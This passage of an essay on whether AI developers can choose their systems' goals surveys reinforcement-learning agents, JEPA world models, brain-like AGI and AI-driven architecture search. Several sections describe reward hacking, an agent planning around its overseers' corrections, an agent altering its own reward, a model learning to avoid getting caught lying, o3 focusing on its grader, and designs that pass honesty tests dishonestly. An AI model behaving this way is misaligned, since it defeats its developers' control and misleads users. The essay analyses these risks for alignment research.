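Ineffable Intelligence is the largest bet on this idea. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April at a $5 billion valuation and is committed to reaching superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Its approach follows AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. Exame's *Quem é David Silver* (2026) noted in April that the company had no established commercial product. Nobody has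 yet shown that an agent trained this way can match the breadth of a language model, although AlphaProof became the first program to win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

An agent that learns from experience needs a reward, and Silver and Sutton list dozens of quantities that could supply one, from exam results to carbon dioxide levels. They suggest that a neural network could turn a user's request into a suitable combination. If the user asked to become fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user's satisfaction would then help correct the network's bad choices. If this worked, it would come close to value loadability, since users could give the same kind of agent almost any goal.

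In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes argues that Silver and Sutton's reward scheme wouldn't work for very capable agents. An agent rewarded for a user's step count could force the user to exercise, or attach the step counter to a paint shaker. Silver and Sutton could answer that the user would complain and the reward would change. Byrnes expects this cycle of testing and correction to work well for a while, then fail once an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it.

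His other objection would apply even to a perfect reward. An agent of this type evaluates a plan using a learned estimate of its reward, because the actual reward arrives only after the agent acts. The two can differ for anything new. Many people refuse to try an addictive drug even though it would trigger reward in their brains. Some people who are already addicted deliberately alter their own reward by taking medicine that makes the drug less rewarding. That is sensible for the person, but if an AI did the same, the programmer who wrote its reward would have lost control of its goal.

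Sutton's Oak Lab wants to build agents that never stop learning, so a developer who gave one the right goal before release would still need a reason to expect it to keep that goal.

### World models

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, also thinks language models won't lead to human-level intelligence. He founded AMI Labs to build systems that predict what happens in the physical world. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* reports that the company raised $1.03 billion before it had a product or any research results of its own.

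His preferred design is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It converts camera images into a compact list of numbers, ignoring unpredictable details such as the exact movement of leaves. It then learns how an action will change that list. To choose an action, a planner can test several in the model and pick the one with the best predicted result. This is a factored architecture, so a developer should be able to change what counts as "best" without changing the other parts.

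A recent theorem describes when the model would be good enough for planning. According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026), Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero proved that one version, LeJEPA, recovers the true variables behind its observations, such as an object's position and speed, up to a rotation. Planning with the recovered variables leads to the same actions as planning with the true ones. The proof requires the true variables to follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution and the data to come from exploring the possible situations evenly.

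The researchers tested this on images of a simulated robot arm with two joints. When the training images covered the arm's positions evenly, the model's representation accounted for about 95% of the variation in the joint angles. When the images came from an agent pursuing a goal, it never accounted for more than 50%, because the agent had kept the arm in a small part of its range. A developer could therefore give the planner a new goal and still have a system that pursued it poorly. Millidge's point about agents that learn only what their reward requires can also apply to a factored design that learns from data gathered for one purpose.

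These systems are improving quickly but remain far behind language models in general ability. Balestriero (2026) reports in *LeWAM* that a new version raised the success rate from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks that involve a lot of physical contact, and from 10.9% to 46.2% on long tasks. The same model can also skip planning and act directly on what it has learned, which is faster but means its goal can no longer be replaced. LeMagIT describes another model, far smaller than leading language models at 1.6 billion parameters, that reportedly matched the best two-billion-parameter models at understanding images with about a third of the decoding work.

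### Brain-like designs and the choice of reward

Byrnes expects that people will eventually build AGI that learns much as the brain does. In his account, most of the cortex starts out knowing nothing and learns a model of the world, while older parts of the brain supply a reward function that makes pain bad and eating when hungry good. Nobody has built such a system. When pressed for a date, Byrnes says 5 to 25 years, but that it could be sooner or later.

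He thinks the source code of a brain-like AGI would have a slot for the reward function, where the programmers could put "whatever they want". If they left the slot empty, the learning algorithm wouldn't supply good motives. For example, MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, would act at random forever if its reward were always zero.

Byrnes uses AlphaZero to illustrate how much depends on this small piece of code. If AlphaZero gets a point for winning at Reversi and loses one for losing, it becomes superb at Reversi. If a programmer swaps the two numbers and retrains it with the same architecture and learning algorithm, it becomes superb at losing, which is a different game with its own strategy.

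A board game is an unusually easy case, because the rules define winning completely. If programmers want an honest AGI and try to punish lying, the reward function can respond only to detected lies, so in practice it punishes getting caught. Byrnes says that nobody knows what reward function would make an AGI care about people. Being free to choose the training objective therefore doesn't let programmers freely choose the AGI's goal.

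He does have one reason to hope that the right reward exists. The human brain's reward function leads to compassion, at least sometimes, and he is trying to work out how. Knowing how it does so would make value loadability more plausible for brain-like systems.

Byrnes also thinks that different kinds of design lead to different goals. Language models learn mostly by imitating people, which gives them some ordinary decency but also keeps them from getting far beyond what people already know. An agent that learns mainly from reward isn't limited in this way, but by default it lacks that decency. If he is right, the most capable systems people can build will also be the least kind, so goals and capabilities will be correlated in practice.

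One commenter on *We need a field of Reward Function Design* thought this contrast was too sharp. The commenter argued that learning from text gives a model many potential ways to behave and reinforcement learning then selects among them, so future language models might have a good deal in common with Byrnes's agents. Results from o3 partly support both views, since reinforcement learning increased the model's focus on its grader, and the released version, after further training, misbehaved much less.

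### One architecture, many goals

Developers can get many different goals from a single architecture. AlphaZero can learn to win or to lose, and the 56 altered copies of Llama, with their 14 different behaviours, all had the same architecture. Even if transformers were the only design that worked, capable systems could still differ greatly in their goals.

Conversely, different architectures could lead to the same goal. A language model, a JEPA and a brain-like AGI could all learn to seek high scores from whatever evaluates them. Pope's evidence that few learning processes work and the claim that powerful minds lie close together on a thin manifold therefore do little to settle how widely AI goals can vary.

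The number of people who can choose a system's goal matters more. Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with suitable computers can download a model and train it further. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in May 2026 that these open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, a leading company and a few rivals will be the only ones deciding what systems at a given level of capability are trained to do for just a few months.

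Few groups can afford to train a leading model from scratch, but changing an existing model's disposition can take only a few thousand examples. People with very different aims can afford that, including some whom no developer would hire. Even if every laboratory used the same careful method, these people could undo its effects, so implementation dependence looks secure for models near today's frontier. They still can't choose just any goal, because they have the same trouble as the laboratories getting training to produce exactly what they intended, and they can work only with the models that developers publish.

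### AI systems that search for designs

If AI systems can do AI research, they might find designs that people would have missed. Until recently, most automated searches for architectures could only choose among options that a person had specified. *EvoTreeNAD* (2026) explains that language models loosen this restriction because they can write and modify a design's code. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) has a language model propose a starting architecture and the range of variations around it, then uses a conventional search to look for the best one. Earlier work had found that starting from a human design helps, and here the language model supplies the starting design instead of a person.

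Language models can also search for learning algorithms. *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026) started from GRPO, a common method of reinforcement learning for language models. Its system repeatedly proposed a change, wrote the code, tested it and used the result to plan the next change. It found better variants, and when the researchers asked for shorter answers, it found variants that favoured them. Nearly all the evidence comes from mathematical problems, so the variants may not help with conversation or programming.

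In *AutoResearch-RL* (2026), an agent edits the code that trains a small language model, runs it and gets a reward based on how well the model predicts unseen text. The measure is bits per byte,

$$\text{BPB} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_t \log_2 p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and $B$ is the length of the text in bytes. If tokens were four bytes long and the model gave each correct one a probability of 1/16, the score would be 1. Lower is better. The paper reports that the agent did better than human experts on a test limited to one chip, partly because it stopped unpromising runs early. It also claims a proof that the search converges to the best possible score, but only within the "reachable configuration space", which leaves open how much of the full design space the agent can reach.

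An agent running ten-minute experiments one after another would complete about 1,000 in a week. Ten yes-or-no choices give 1,024 combinations, and twenty give about a million, which would take the agent about 20 years to test. The results therefore depend heavily on where the search starts and which changes seem worth trying. GRPO and the small language model were both human designs, and a language model's proposals draw on the human research it has read. These searches have helped developers explore designs close to existing ones, but there is much less evidence that they reach distant ones.

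The laboratories' own figures suggest that such work is growing fast. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. In *Research acceleration*, also published in September, OpenAI said it had an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks a skilled researcher would need a few days to finish. People still set the priorities and, according to Help Net Security, had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Neither figure measures how much the resulting designs differ from earlier ones.

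Bits per byte also doesn't measure anything about goals. If two training methods predict text equally well but one tends to produce a system that deceives its users, the score doesn't favor the other. If the deceptive one predicts even slightly better, the search will choose it. Researchers could add a test of honesty to the score, but an automated search would then select designs that pass the test, including any that pass it dishonestly.
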